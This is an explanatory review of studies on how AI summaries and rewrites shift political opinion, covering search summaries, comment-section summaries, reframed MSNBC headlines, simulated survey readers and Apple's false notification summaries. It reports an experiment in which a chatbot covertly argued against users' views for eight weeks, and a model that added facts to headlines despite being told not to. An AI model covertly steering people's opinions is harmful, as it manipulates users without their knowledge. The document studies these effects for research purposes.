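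Length also matters. A writer has many chances to stress one side or build sympathy in six to eight paragraphs, but fewer in a typical search summary, which is only a few sentences long. However, leaving out a single fact may have a larger effect in a shorter text.

The experiment compared GPT-4o's default summaries with Wikipedia articles and found that the summaries' readers ended up more liberal. This doesn't show that either text was neutral. Karell and colleagues write that they don't believe any source can be unbiased, Wikipedia included. They used Wikipedia because people might plausibly read it instead of an AI summary. No group went without a text, so the default summaries may have made readers more liberal, or Wikipedia's articles may have made them more conservative.

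The two slanted versions offer another point of comparison. Halfway between the averages of their readers is

(3.67 + 3.36) / 2 ≈ 3.52.

Readers of the default summaries were about 0.05 points to the liberal side of the halfway point, and readers of Wikipedia were about 0.05 points to the conservative side, so by this measure the two texts were equally far from neutral. But the halfway point can't be treated as exactly neutral, because the model may have carried out one political instruction more fully than the other.

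The AI texts were also easier to read, which could have shifted opinion without any slant. Someone who understands and remembers why the workers went on strike may feel more sympathy for them. Clarity can't explain all the results, because readers of the equally memorable conservative summaries shifted the other way, but it could account for part of the small gap between the default summaries and Wikipedia. Testing a version of Wikipedia's text that a person had rewritten in simpler language would have separated the effect of clarity from that of slant.

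Finally, the default result depends on two texts that the researchers collected from one model in the spring of 2024. They also found that GPT-4o tended to give liberal framings to many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even when it wasn't given the role of historian and teacher. This makes it less likely that the two default texts were flukes. But readers saw only those two, and newer models may lean more, less or in another direction. The laboratory tests of news summaries found some signs of a default lean, though their measures were too weak to prove it.

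### Whether small effects add up

Few people read only one AI summary, so a small effect could matter if it accumulates. In the Yale University press release *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell said the effects "are modest but could compound" for people who often use chatbots for factual information. He told Dolan that finding out whether they do would take further research. The experiment couldn't measure any compounding, because participants read the texts in one sitting and answered the questions immediately afterwards.

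For effects to build up, each one has to last until the next. The best available evidence on how long they last comes from persuasive conversations. In a British experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o was still there a month later. If e is the effect of one reading and r the share that remains by the time of the next, repeated readings can move someone by at most

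e + er + er² + … = e / (1 − r).

Suppose a summary moves someone by 0.1 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month. With one summary a month, the total can never exceed 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17 points. With one a week, and the same rate of fading, the limit is about 0.5. With one a day it would be more than 3 points, but someone who starts in the middle of a five-point scale can move at most 2, so after enough readings each new summary must add less.

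Even the weekly figure is a high estimate, because it assumes that every summary covers the same issue and leans the same way, while real readers read about many different issues. It also takes its rate of fading from research on conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message in that research. The effect of reading alone may fade faster.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested influence over months more directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a preregistered experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

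Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade.

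The covert effect was only about a quarter as large as the 0.14 standard deviations that the Yale team found after a single sitting, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Everyone in the Yale experiment read the texts, so its figure measures the effect of reading them. In the eight-week study, the chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and many users may seldom have mentioned it, so that figure also reflects how often people were exposed in ordinary use. If only one person in five ever mentioned the policy, for example, the effect on those people would have been about 0.17 standard deviations, slightly more than that of the default summaries.

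People could be exposed to search summaries more than to such a chatbot, because the summaries appear without being requested and cover whatever a person looks up. A default lean also pushes everyone in the same direction, while the covert chatbot always argued against the user, who already had an opinion on the policy. Readers are less resistant to a summary of an unfamiliar event. But the chatbot, unlike the default summaries, was built to persuade, so its small effect is still a reason to doubt that milder slants will have a large cumulative effect.

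Some writers doubt that AI persuasion matters much outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that the hard part is getting people's attention. This is less of an obstacle for summaries, because people who look something up are already paying attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, despite the strong results in studies.

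A default lean would be hard to notice even if it were having an effect, since it needs no campaign that anyone could expose. If the 13% of US adults who get news from chatbots all moved 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, as readers of the default summaries did, the national average would move by about 0.3 points, far too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

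## Summaries above search results and online discussions

Participants in the Yale experiment saw one account of each event and nothing that contradicted it. On a search page, an AI summary appears alongside other sources, and on social media it may appear above the discussion it summarizes. Readers in these settings can compare the summary with other material, though they may not do so.

### A one-sided summary on a balanced page

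In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. (This is a different team from the one that counted Google's AI Overviews.) These are health topics, but raw milk sales and fluoridation are also political questions that US state and local governments decide.

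Each page had 12 results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. The web addresses were invented so that no familiar name could affect readers' trust, and readers could not open the results.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of about 400. One group saw only search results. The other four also saw a summary of about 100 words, which stressed either benefits or harms and appeared either at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the search results alone, so they repeated one side of those results without adding new facts. For raw milk, one summary mentioned possible protection against asthma and allergies, while the other listed dangerous bacteria and the illnesses they cause.

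Participants then rated the product or practice on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. They also said how likely they were to use it and whether they supported a policy such as restricting raw milk sales. The table gives effect sizes (Cohen's d) relative to the group that saw no summary.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.25 | −0.27 |
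| Intention to use | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Policy view | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

The policy question measured support for restrictions, but the published scores fell when the summary stressed harms. The researchers report that policy views moved toward the summary's position, so a lower score presumably means more support for restrictions.

Attitudes moved by about 8 points in either direction on a scale from 0 to 100. These effects are small by the usual convention, and similar to the effect of the liberal summaries in the Yale experiment. But they came from a single short text that appeared on the same page as the evidence against it.

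Only the summaries of harms significantly changed policy views. The difference between the effects of warnings and praise was not itself significant (p = 0.097), so the result doesn't establish that warnings are more persuasive.

Some of the effect may come from repetition. People with a summary spent an average of 99 seconds on the page, compared with 86 seconds for those without one. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in reading time among the five groups. But combining the four summary groups gives a gap of about 12 seconds, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 seconds, so people with a summary probably did read for longer. Their extra text was all on one side. No group saw a balanced summary or a one-sided text by a human writer, so the experiment can't show whether AI summaries have any special effect.

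An older study suggests that slanted text above search results can shift voting preferences even when no language model wrote it. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested answer boxes, the short extracts that Google began showing above its results in 2014. Their participants were US voters who knew almost nothing about the two candidates in Australia's 2010 election. In one experiment, 119 people saw a box that called one candidate "the better candidate" above balanced search results. Their voting preference moved toward that candidate by 0.9 points on an 11-point scale (d = 0.26).

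However, their ratings of the candidates' likeability and trustworthiness did not change significantly. The box contained little information, so people seem to have followed its recommendation without forming a better impression of the candidate. In another experiment, with 421 people, the search results already favored one candidate, and adding a box with the same slant made no significant difference. A slanted summary may therefore matter most when the rest of the page is balanced, as it was in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

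### Does the first thing people read matter most?

Xu and colleagues propose two explanations for their results. One is that people use mental shortcuts (heuristics) when their attention is limited. Weighing 12 conflicting results takes effort, and a summary offers a ready-made conclusion. The other is that people anchor on whatever they read first, which is similar to what Ecker and colleagues suggested about headlines.

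If anchoring is at work, a summary should influence readers more at the top of the page than in the middle. Compared with the group that saw no summary, average attitudes changed as follows on the six-point scale.

| Summary | At the top | In the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +0.46 | +0.31 |
| Harms | −0.51 | −0.26 |

The summary's position had a significant effect on attitudes overall, but when benefits and harms were analyzed separately, the difference was significant only for harms. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy views. Summaries in the middle still had about two-thirds as much effect as those placed first for benefits, and about half as much for harms, so being first can explain only part of their influence.

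The test of anchoring was also indirect, because people don't necessarily read a page from top to bottom. A long summary with subheadings stands out among short search results, so some people may have read it first even when it was in the middle. That would make anchoring look weaker than it is.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) controlled the order in which people read AI summaries and customer reviews. In the preregistered experiment, 278 people judged four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. They read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order, and rated the product after each step. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, and the summary and reviews agreed for some products and conflicted for others.

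The researchers estimated that a summary moved people's attitudes toward its position by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, but only 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved more toward the reviews.

This is stronger evidence for anchoring, and suggests that reading the original material can undo a misleading first impression. But everyone in this experiment had to read the reviews, whereas few search users open a summary's sources. People may also hold on to first impressions about politics more firmly than those about garbage bags.

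Participants often did not notice the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether AI summaries affect them.

The evidence for mental shortcuts is less direct. Xu and colleagues did not measure how carefully people weighed the results, and the reading times do not suggest that participants who saw a summary skipped the rest of the page. The best support comes from differences between participants.

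### Who moved more

Summaries of benefits influenced people more if they were less familiar with the topic. For each point on a six-point familiarity scale, the effect on attitudes fell by 0.19 points. The average effect was 0.375 points, so it would roughly double for someone two points less familiar than average and nearly disappear for someone two points more familiar. Familiarity did not significantly change the effect of summaries of harms.

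Xu and colleagues suggest that the benefits were new to people who knew little about the topic, and that new arguments are more persuasive than familiar ones. Karell also expected the Yale team's summaries to work best on events that few people know well. However, participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the summary may have affected their ratings.

Summaries of benefits also had a larger effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who trusted AI more in general, and summaries of harms had a larger effect on their intentions and policy views. This fits the idea that people use the summary as a shortcut, since someone who trusts the source has less reason to check it.

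These comparisons were exploratory. They included 12 tests of whether a summary affected some people more than others, one for each combination of two characteristics, two kinds of summary and three outcomes. Six were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result on average, so the overall pattern is probably real, but any single result could be due to chance.

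About three-quarters of participants shown a summary reported noticing and reading it. They found summaries of harms more useful than summaries of benefits but trusted the two about equally. Roughly a fifth of all participants were wrong about whether their page had contained an AI summary, and excluding them did not change the main results.

### The researchers chose the slant

Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to highlight only the benefits or only the harms, so the summaries were one-sided. A faithful summary of the same page would have included both sides and might have moved opinion very little. The experiment shows how slanted summaries affect readers, but not how often real search summaries are slanted. Accuracy checks on Google's AI Overviews can't show that either.

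Some slant may arise without such an instruction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writing and editing tools systematically changed the direction of people's messages on contested topics, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. But editing a post is a different task from summarizing search results, so the size of any slant could differ.

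### Summaries of what other people think

Facebook has begun placing AI summaries of commenters' general views above some comment sections, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. These summaries can influence readers through the arguments they repeat and the impression they give of how many people agree.

*Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 144 participants that compared summaries describing a discussion in words with summaries giving the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. According to a review of the paper on the website CHI 2026 map, the participants were from the US, and GPT-4.5 generated the six discussions, which resembled Reddit threads and were either civil or toxic.

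The percentages moved people further toward the majority view than reading the comments alone did. In polarized discussions, the written summaries made opinion seem more balanced than it was and reduced how much people changed their minds.

Suppose ten people comment on the Harwick bus vote. Eight want fares back, and two want buses to stay free. One summary reports that 80% of commenters want fares back. Another reads, "Some commenters want fares back to pay for road repair, while others say free buses help people without cars." Both are accurate, but readers of the second can't tell that one side is four times as large as the other.

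It isn't obvious which summary is better for readers. The percentage describes the discussion correctly, but people who comment are a small, self-selected group, and most of Harwick may want to keep the buses free. The written summary gives readers the wrong idea about the ten commenters but may give them a more realistic idea of the town. Percentages are also easy to manipulate. If 12 of 20 commenters support free buses, ten fake accounts opposing them would lower the figure from 60% to 40%.

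The results come from a fairly small sample and artificial discussions. On a real platform, people may know some of the commenters, and the arguments may continue for days. Either difference could make the majority's views more or less persuasive than in the experiment.

### Better comments and less engagement

A summary can also affect what people write. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on simulated social media platforms. The summaries improved the quality of users' comments without systematically making them more toxic or negative, but people engaged less with the discussions.

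The two results may be connected. Suppose ten people would normally comment, five with a quality score of 3 and five with a score of 5, for an average of 4. If the summary leads three of the weaker writers to leave without commenting, the average rises to about 4.4 even though nobody writes better. Comparing the quality of everyone's comments, including those of people who would normally have stayed silent, would show whether the summaries help people write better.

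*Through aggregation to deliberation?* (Peters and Ziegele, 2026) tested summaries of online discussions with 643 participants. The summaries made people feel less overloaded and increased their knowledge. People who felt less overloaded and more knowledgeable were more willing to comment and tended to write better comments. Summaries organized around facts taught people more than those organized around opinions or arguments.

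This seems to conflict with the lower engagement that Heseltine and colleagues found. Govers and colleagues found no significant effect on willingness to take part, according to CHI 2026 map. But the studies measured different things. A person may feel better prepared to comment after reading a summary and still leave sooner, because the summary has already given them what they came for.

Heseltine and colleagues also found that comments became closer in meaning to the summary. They interpret this as anchoring, in which the summary influences what users discuss. Users didn't necessarily adopt its opinions. If a summary of the Harwick discussion mentions road repair, a supporter of free buses might reply that the road accounts aren't public yet. That comment would resemble the summary because both are about roads, even though it argues against the summary's point.

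A shared starting point could still narrow a discussion if nobody raises what the summary left out. But AI doesn't always have this effect. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents joined discussions and wrote their own comments. On a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning, the average similarity between human posts was 0.40 in discussions without AI and about 0.30 in discussions with it, so people covered a wider range of ideas when AI took part. AI participants may have a different effect from summaries because they can take a conversation in several directions, while a summary gives everyone the same list of points.

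### Persuasion by arguments and by majorities

Xu and colleagues tested search summaries that gave reasons, such as the bacteria in raw milk. A percentage above a discussion gives no reasons, so when it shifts readers' views more than the comments alone do, the additional influence must come from what others seem to think.

Ordinary comments show readers both the arguments against a post and how many people object to it. In an experiment by Donati (2026), people who saw opposing comments under an organization's post came to view the organization more negatively, expressed less progressive attitudes and donated less. They may have found the objections convincing, or they may have concluded that many people disapproved. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some participants only the arguments and others only the number of objectors.

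Readers can guard against misleading summaries of search results and of online discussions in different ways. A reader told that raw milk can contain Salmonella can check the claim and look for evidence against it. If a summary reports that 80% of commenters oppose free buses, the reader can check the count, but the count doesn't show whether the buses are worth their cost. The reader needs to know who commented and why.

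Following a majority can still be reasonable when a question has a correct answer and people judge it independently. Suppose 11 commenters each have a 60% chance of being right about whether free fares caused the rise in ridership. If they reach their views separately, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If all 11 repeat the same article, the majority will be right 60% of the time, no more often than a single commenter.

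An AI summary at the top of a discussion could make commenters' views less independent. If they all read it first and it leaves out the rail closure, many may make the same mistake about ridership. If a later summary then reports that most commenters credit free fares, it would present the first summary's influence as independent agreement.

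## Experiments with news rewritten to sound less partisan

Some researchers deliberately use language models to tone down the stance of partisan articles, as browsers do without being asked. The researchers hope that people will then consider the other side's news more fairly.

Earlier work on this idea mostly examined the rewritten texts. In *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025), GPT-4o mini rewrote biased news paragraphs at three strengths, and people judged how much bias remained. In *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing* (2024), professional news editors ranked chatbots' rewrites. According to Feroz and Kunst, the chatbots often introduced factual errors or altered the meaning. Feroz and Kunst then tested whether such rewriting makes readers trust news from the other political side more.

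### Milder words and deeper reframing

Feroz and Kunst preregistered two experiments with the same ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, each with a one-line description. From a set of 20, they chose the ten that conservatives in a pilot study had trusted least. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote them, and participants saw each headline in its original or new wording, at random. For each headline, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether it was trustworthy, whether it told the whole story, and whether they were open to considering the piece's perspective.

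In the first experiment, o3-mini could only replace emotionally charged words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". The 176 Republicans in the analysis rated the original and milder headlines almost identically. Trust rose by 0.05 points and openness by 0.04, and neither change was significant. The milder headlines didn't seem significantly less biased against conservatives either.

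Another 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side and rated the milder ones as slightly less biased (59.4 against 63.1 on a scale from 0 to 100). People can evidently notice the difference when they compare, but readers ordinarily see only one version. A publisher that tests softer wording by showing people both versions could therefore easily overestimate its effect.

In the second experiment, o3-mini could rephrase whole sentences. It was instructed to lower the emotional intensity and match "a conservative communication style" while preserving the facts and core viewpoints. The analysis covered 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. Conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points, their openness by about 0.32, and their sense that the headline told the whole story by 0.15. Liberals showed no backlash, and their trust rose by 0.16.

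These figures are points on the rating scale. The gain in conservatives' trust equals about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings in the pilot study had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the effect size is roughly

d = 0.37 / 1.7 ≈ 0.22,

which is small. Familiarity with the topic made a much larger difference, with trust 0.89 points higher for each standard deviation of familiarity.

The rewriting raised trust more among people who distrust the media. The increase was 0.36 points for participants one standard deviation below the average in media trust and 0.17 points for those one standard deviation above it. Feroz and Kunst suggest that distrustful readers expect slant and notice when it is missing. How strongly people identified with their political side made no significant difference to the effect.

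Feroz and Kunst conclude that perceived bias depends more on framing than on individual words. The two experiments used different people and took place three months apart, but the gap between their results is too large to plausibly be due to chance. However, the new instructions both allowed deeper edits and asked for a style that suits conservatives, so a rewrite of the same depth in a neutral style might have had a smaller effect. The effect would probably also be smaller for headlines that conservatives distrust less to begin with, and it may not hold when liberals read headlines from Fox News.

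### One headline in three versions

One of the ten headlines was about an executive order by Donald Trump affecting the Civil Rights Act.

| Version | Headline | Description of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" | Its target is making it easier for businesses to discriminate in hiring |
| Milder words | "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate" | Its aim is making it easier for businesses to discriminate in hiring |
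| Reframed | "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination" | Its purpose is to simplify hiring regulations, which "could permit" discrimination |

Even the word swaps changed the meaning. An executive order is an action, and "criticism" makes it sound like a speech.

The reframed version changes much more. The author accused Trump of licensing discrimination, but the new headline only reports that somebody views his stance that way. A reader who thinks the order is harmless could accept the new headline as true and still reject the original. The new description also says the White House wants to simplify regulations, which neither the original headline nor its description mentions. The model was given only those two lines and was told not to add facts.

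A summary can attribute an opinion without weakening it in this way. The faithful Harwick summary attributed the demand to the columnist, while "Free buses viewed as worth keeping" would leave out both the columnist and the demand.

Feroz and Kunst had conservative raters compare the versions to check whether the rewriting preserved the meaning. The raters gave the reframed headlines an average of 5.31 on a scale where 7 means identical meaning. But in 38.1% of their judgments, they said that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed, compared with 24.0% for the milder wording. All the raters were conservative, and MSNBC's columnists, or readers who agree with them, might have been stricter about what counts as the same opinion.

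The researchers argue that changes in meaning did not drive the results, because the effects stayed the same when they adjusted for how similar each pair of headlines was. That is a weak test because each pair has a single similarity score, shared by the original and the rewrite, so adjusting for it could hardly alter the difference between them. A better test would be whether trust rose more for headlines whose meaning had changed more.

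### Simulated readers and real ones

Some companies and researchers would like to test texts on simulated readers, which are cheaper than people. Feroz and Kunst therefore repeated both experiments with language models in place of participants. They gave the models each participant's age, gender, race and questionnaire scores, and asked them to respond as that person. The table shows how the rewriting changed the ratings given by real conservatives and by those simulated by o3-mini, which had also rewritten the headlines.

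| Rating | Milder words: real | Milder words: simulated | Reframed: real | Reframed: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |
| Trust | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| Openness | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.55 |

The simulated readers responded to milder words that had no measurable effect on people. Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, produced the same error. All six models overestimated how much the reframed headlines reduced perceived bias, and three wrongly predicted a backlash among liberals. The models also predicted the largest effects among people with a strong political identity, but the trait that mattered was low trust in the media.

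Simulated answers also varied less than real ones. In the first experiment, the 95% range for the effect on trust was 0.24 points wide for people and 0.09 for the same number of simulated readers. Small differences in the simulated results therefore look certain, and adding more simulated readers would only make a wrong result look more precise.

A company that relied on simulated readers would have adopted the word swaps, which achieve nothing, and might have rejected the reframing for fear it would annoy liberals. Simulated readers may still help in choosing which texts to test on people. Feroz and Kunst cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which language models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, though they usually exaggerated the size. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5, the newest of the six used to simulate readers, was often the furthest off.

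The same problem could affect studies that use a language model to label political stance, as the browser audit did, because the model may detect a softening that readers wouldn't notice.

### Emotional tone and missing viewpoints

Reframing can change both how emotional a text is and which viewpoints it contains. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada and colleagues varied the two separately, using an article about local emergency managers who no longer count on help from FEMA, the US disaster agency. Language models rewrote the article in four versions, combining either neutral or highly emotional language with either several viewpoints or only one. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original.

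Readers rated all five texts similarly. On a seven-point scale, perceived bias averaged 5.00 for the original, 4.80 for the neutral version with several viewpoints and 5.36 for the emotional version with several viewpoints. None of the differences between versions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Readers also did not clearly notice when a viewpoint was missing, rating the imbalance of the arguments at 5.38 and 5.42 in the one-sided versions and 5.33 in the original.

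The groups were too small to rule out modest effects. The paper's figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.24 for trust, which gives a margin of error of

1.96 × 1.24 × √(2/45) ≈ 0.51

for the difference between two versions. The 0.37-point gain that Feroz and Kunst found would not have been significant here.

Emotional language did affect how people felt. Disgust averaged 2.62 out of 5 for the original and 3.36 for both emotional versions, and anxiety rose too. But the neutral version with several viewpoints didn't leave readers calmer than the original did, and its disgust rating of 3.07 was not significantly different from the original's. The original was probably already fairly sober, so a neutral rewrite had little emotional language to remove.

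### More engaging, and more partisan

Publishers also have a commercial reason to use AI to make articles more engaging, and this can make the articles more partisan. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write a more engaging version of each of 13,508 New York Times articles. The same model then scored every version from 1 to 10 for how engaging and how politically divisive it was. Human ratings of about 1,000 articles agreed fairly well with the model's scores.

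The researchers asked only for more engaging articles, but the median divisiveness score rose from 6 to 7, and the average rose from 5.53 to 5.89, or about 0.15 standard deviations. When they asked for less engaging versions, the average fell to 3.09.

To break this link, Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on two goals at once. The training rewarded a weighted sum,

reward = w × engagement + (1 − w) × low divisiveness,

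where w sets how much engagement counts, and in the main test both goals counted equally. Google's Gemini then compared the results with the original articles. A model trained only for engagement raised divisiveness by 1.75 points, while the model with two goals raised it by 0.80 and kept most of the gain in engagement.

The articles were therefore still more partisan than the originals. For example, the model with two goals gave the headline "Senators Left in the Dark While the White House Shines" to a report that senators had little access to COVID-19 tests while the White House tested often. Cheng and colleagues got a better result when they first trained a model to write less divisive text and then added engagement as the second goal. This kept engagement about the same as in the originals and reduced divisiveness by 0.78 points.

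The study found that the texts changed, but it didn't measure readers' opinions. It shows how a company could unintentionally give news a political slant just by asking for summaries that hold people's attention.

### What disclosure did and did not do

In the FEMA experiment, after readers of the rewritten versions gave their first ratings, the researchers told them that AI had modified the article, showed them the original and asked for the ratings again. The abstract of *When AI Rewrites the News* describes a modest improvement in trust, but the results section reports a drop of about 0.26 points (d = 0.21). Trust fell for three of the four versions and rose slightly for the neutral one with several viewpoints, though none of these changes was significant on its own. Ratings of bias hardly changed.

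Readers learned about the AI and also saw the original, so the drop in trust may have come from knowing that AI was involved or from seeing what it had changed. Telling some participants about the AI without showing them the original would separate the two effects.

The amount of detail in an AI disclosure also seems to matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read AI-assisted news with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a paragraph-long one. The paragraph explained what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Only the paragraph lowered trust and made people less willing to subscribe, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred it.

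Both kinds of disclosure made people more likely to use a token to check an article's source. For rewritten news, this may matter more than the ratings, since readers can find the author's original wording in the source. But in interviews, participants said they checked mainly because the topic interested them. In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026), readers suggested details they could open if they wanted, and a display of how much of an article came from AI.

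AI labels don't seem to make policy messages less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), the messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels had no significant effect.

Readers could see from these labels that AI had written or edited a text, but not how its political message had changed. A label such as "AI has softened the author's criticism", with a link to the original, would be more useful to a reader of the reframed MSNBC headline than "edited with AI". None of these experiments tested a label like that.

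### A fairer hearing, but for what?

The best argument for this kind of rewriting is that people often reject an opinion before considering it, because the wording shows that it comes from the other side. Feroz and Kunst value getting people to consider opposing views in itself, since democratic debate requires citizens to weigh views they don't already hold. Their method worked best on people who trust the media least, and it did MSNBC no measurable harm among liberals. They didn't test whether anyone changed their mind about an issue, and a conservative could consider the argument about the Civil Rights Act and still reject it.

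But softer wording also hides where the author stands, as the browsers' summaries do. It could also make a false story more believable. Feroz and Kunst acknowledge that risk and recommend using the technique only on fact-checked content. They did not select their headlines based on accuracy, so they can't say whether softer wording affects true and false ones differently.

Columnists can approve a calmer headline like any other edit, but they lose control of what they appear to believe if an accusation is softened to "viewed as" without their knowledge. A company that can rewrite a column in a conservative style for conservatives can also write another version for liberals, so two neighbors could argue about the column without realizing that they had read different claims.

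Readers accept some kinds of softening. Participants in the FEMA study were asked about an opt-in feature that summarizes distressing news in a less upsetting way without altering its facts or narrative. Only 8.9% said they would not be comfortable with it at all. About 29% were comfortable without conditions, 34% wanted clear labeling and 25% wanted human oversight. This is good evidence that people accept softening they have chosen, but it doesn't show that they would accept a hidden change to an author's position.

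It is also unclear how much of the greater openness was to the author's view. It is easier to consider that some people see a risk of discrimination than that the president has permitted it. Testing a third headline, "Trump's order permits discrimination, MSNBC columnist argues", could help settle this. It is calm but keeps the accusation and attributes it to the columnist. If conservatives were as open to this version as to the reframed one, publishers could make headlines less off-putting to them without hiding the author's position. If they were less open to it, much of the improvement probably came from weakening the claim.

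## Apple's false news alerts

In late 2024, some iPhones began to display alerts about events that had never happened, under the names of the BBC, the New York Times and other outlets. By contrast, the language model that reframed MSNBC's headlines made the opinions milder but kept the events the same.

The phones were running Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that Apple had released widely in October 2024 and brought to the UK that December. One feature replaces a stack of notifications from the same app with a single short summary. It was optional and, according to the BBC, worked only on recent iPhones and some iPads and Macs.

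### From "Netanyahu arrested" to "Pete Hegseth fired"

The error that drew the most attention came in the week of the UK launch. A summary under BBC News's name began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, the head of a US health insurer, but he had not shot himself. The other two items in the summary, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

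More errors followed in January. The BBC reported two about sport in *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, and Silicon UK's *Apple's AI Produces False Headline About Darts Championship* quotes one of them. The US broadcaster KRDO published the text of a false alert about Donald Trump's incoming government.

| Date | Outlet named | Summary | What had happened |
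|---|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2024 | New York Times | "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest |
| December 2024 | BBC News | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Mangione was in custody and had not shot himself |
| January 3, 2025 | BBC | Luke Littler has won the darts world championship | Littler had won the semi-final |
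| January 3, 2025 | BBC Sport | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | The story was about a Brazilian player; Nadal is Spanish |
| January 15, 2025 | Washington Post | "Pete Hegseth fired; Trump tariffs impact inflation; Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio confirmed" | Trump had not yet taken office, and all three people were still nominees |

Fowler (2025), the Washington Post's technology columnist, received the last of these. Fowler had earlier received a summary with the false claim that Trump had endorsed Tim Walz, who was running for vice president on the opposing ticket.

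Most of the evidence comes from screenshots and posts by journalists. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot about Netanyahu, and the New York Times declined to comment. People are also more likely to post a shocking or funny mistake than a dull one, so the known cases can't show how often the summaries were wrong. Users could report errors to Apple, but when the BBC first covered the problem, Apple had not said how many reports it had received. Nobody outside the company systematically tested the alerts the way European broadcasters audited AI assistants.

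### A month of complaints, and a return with labels

The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders then urged Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). A BBC spokesperson told CNN that some of the summaries "completely contradict" the original BBC content.

Apple did not respond to the BBC until January. It then promised a software update "in the coming weeks", according to City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of 'misleading' headlines*. The update was to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics said this did not go far enough, since labelled alerts could still be false.

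The Washington Post alert appeared on January 15. A day later, Apple switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next update, iOS 18.3, and said they would return once it had improved them. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* calls this a rare U-turn, because Apple often doesn't respond to criticism. Other apps kept their summaries, which now appeared in italics. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple also added a warning in the phone's settings that the feature could make errors.

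Reporters Without Borders said the feature should not return until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No current language model could meet that condition. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, told the BBC that companies can't guarantee that a model will never make things up unless people check its output. Taken literally, the demand would require a human editor to check every summary, or a permanent ban.

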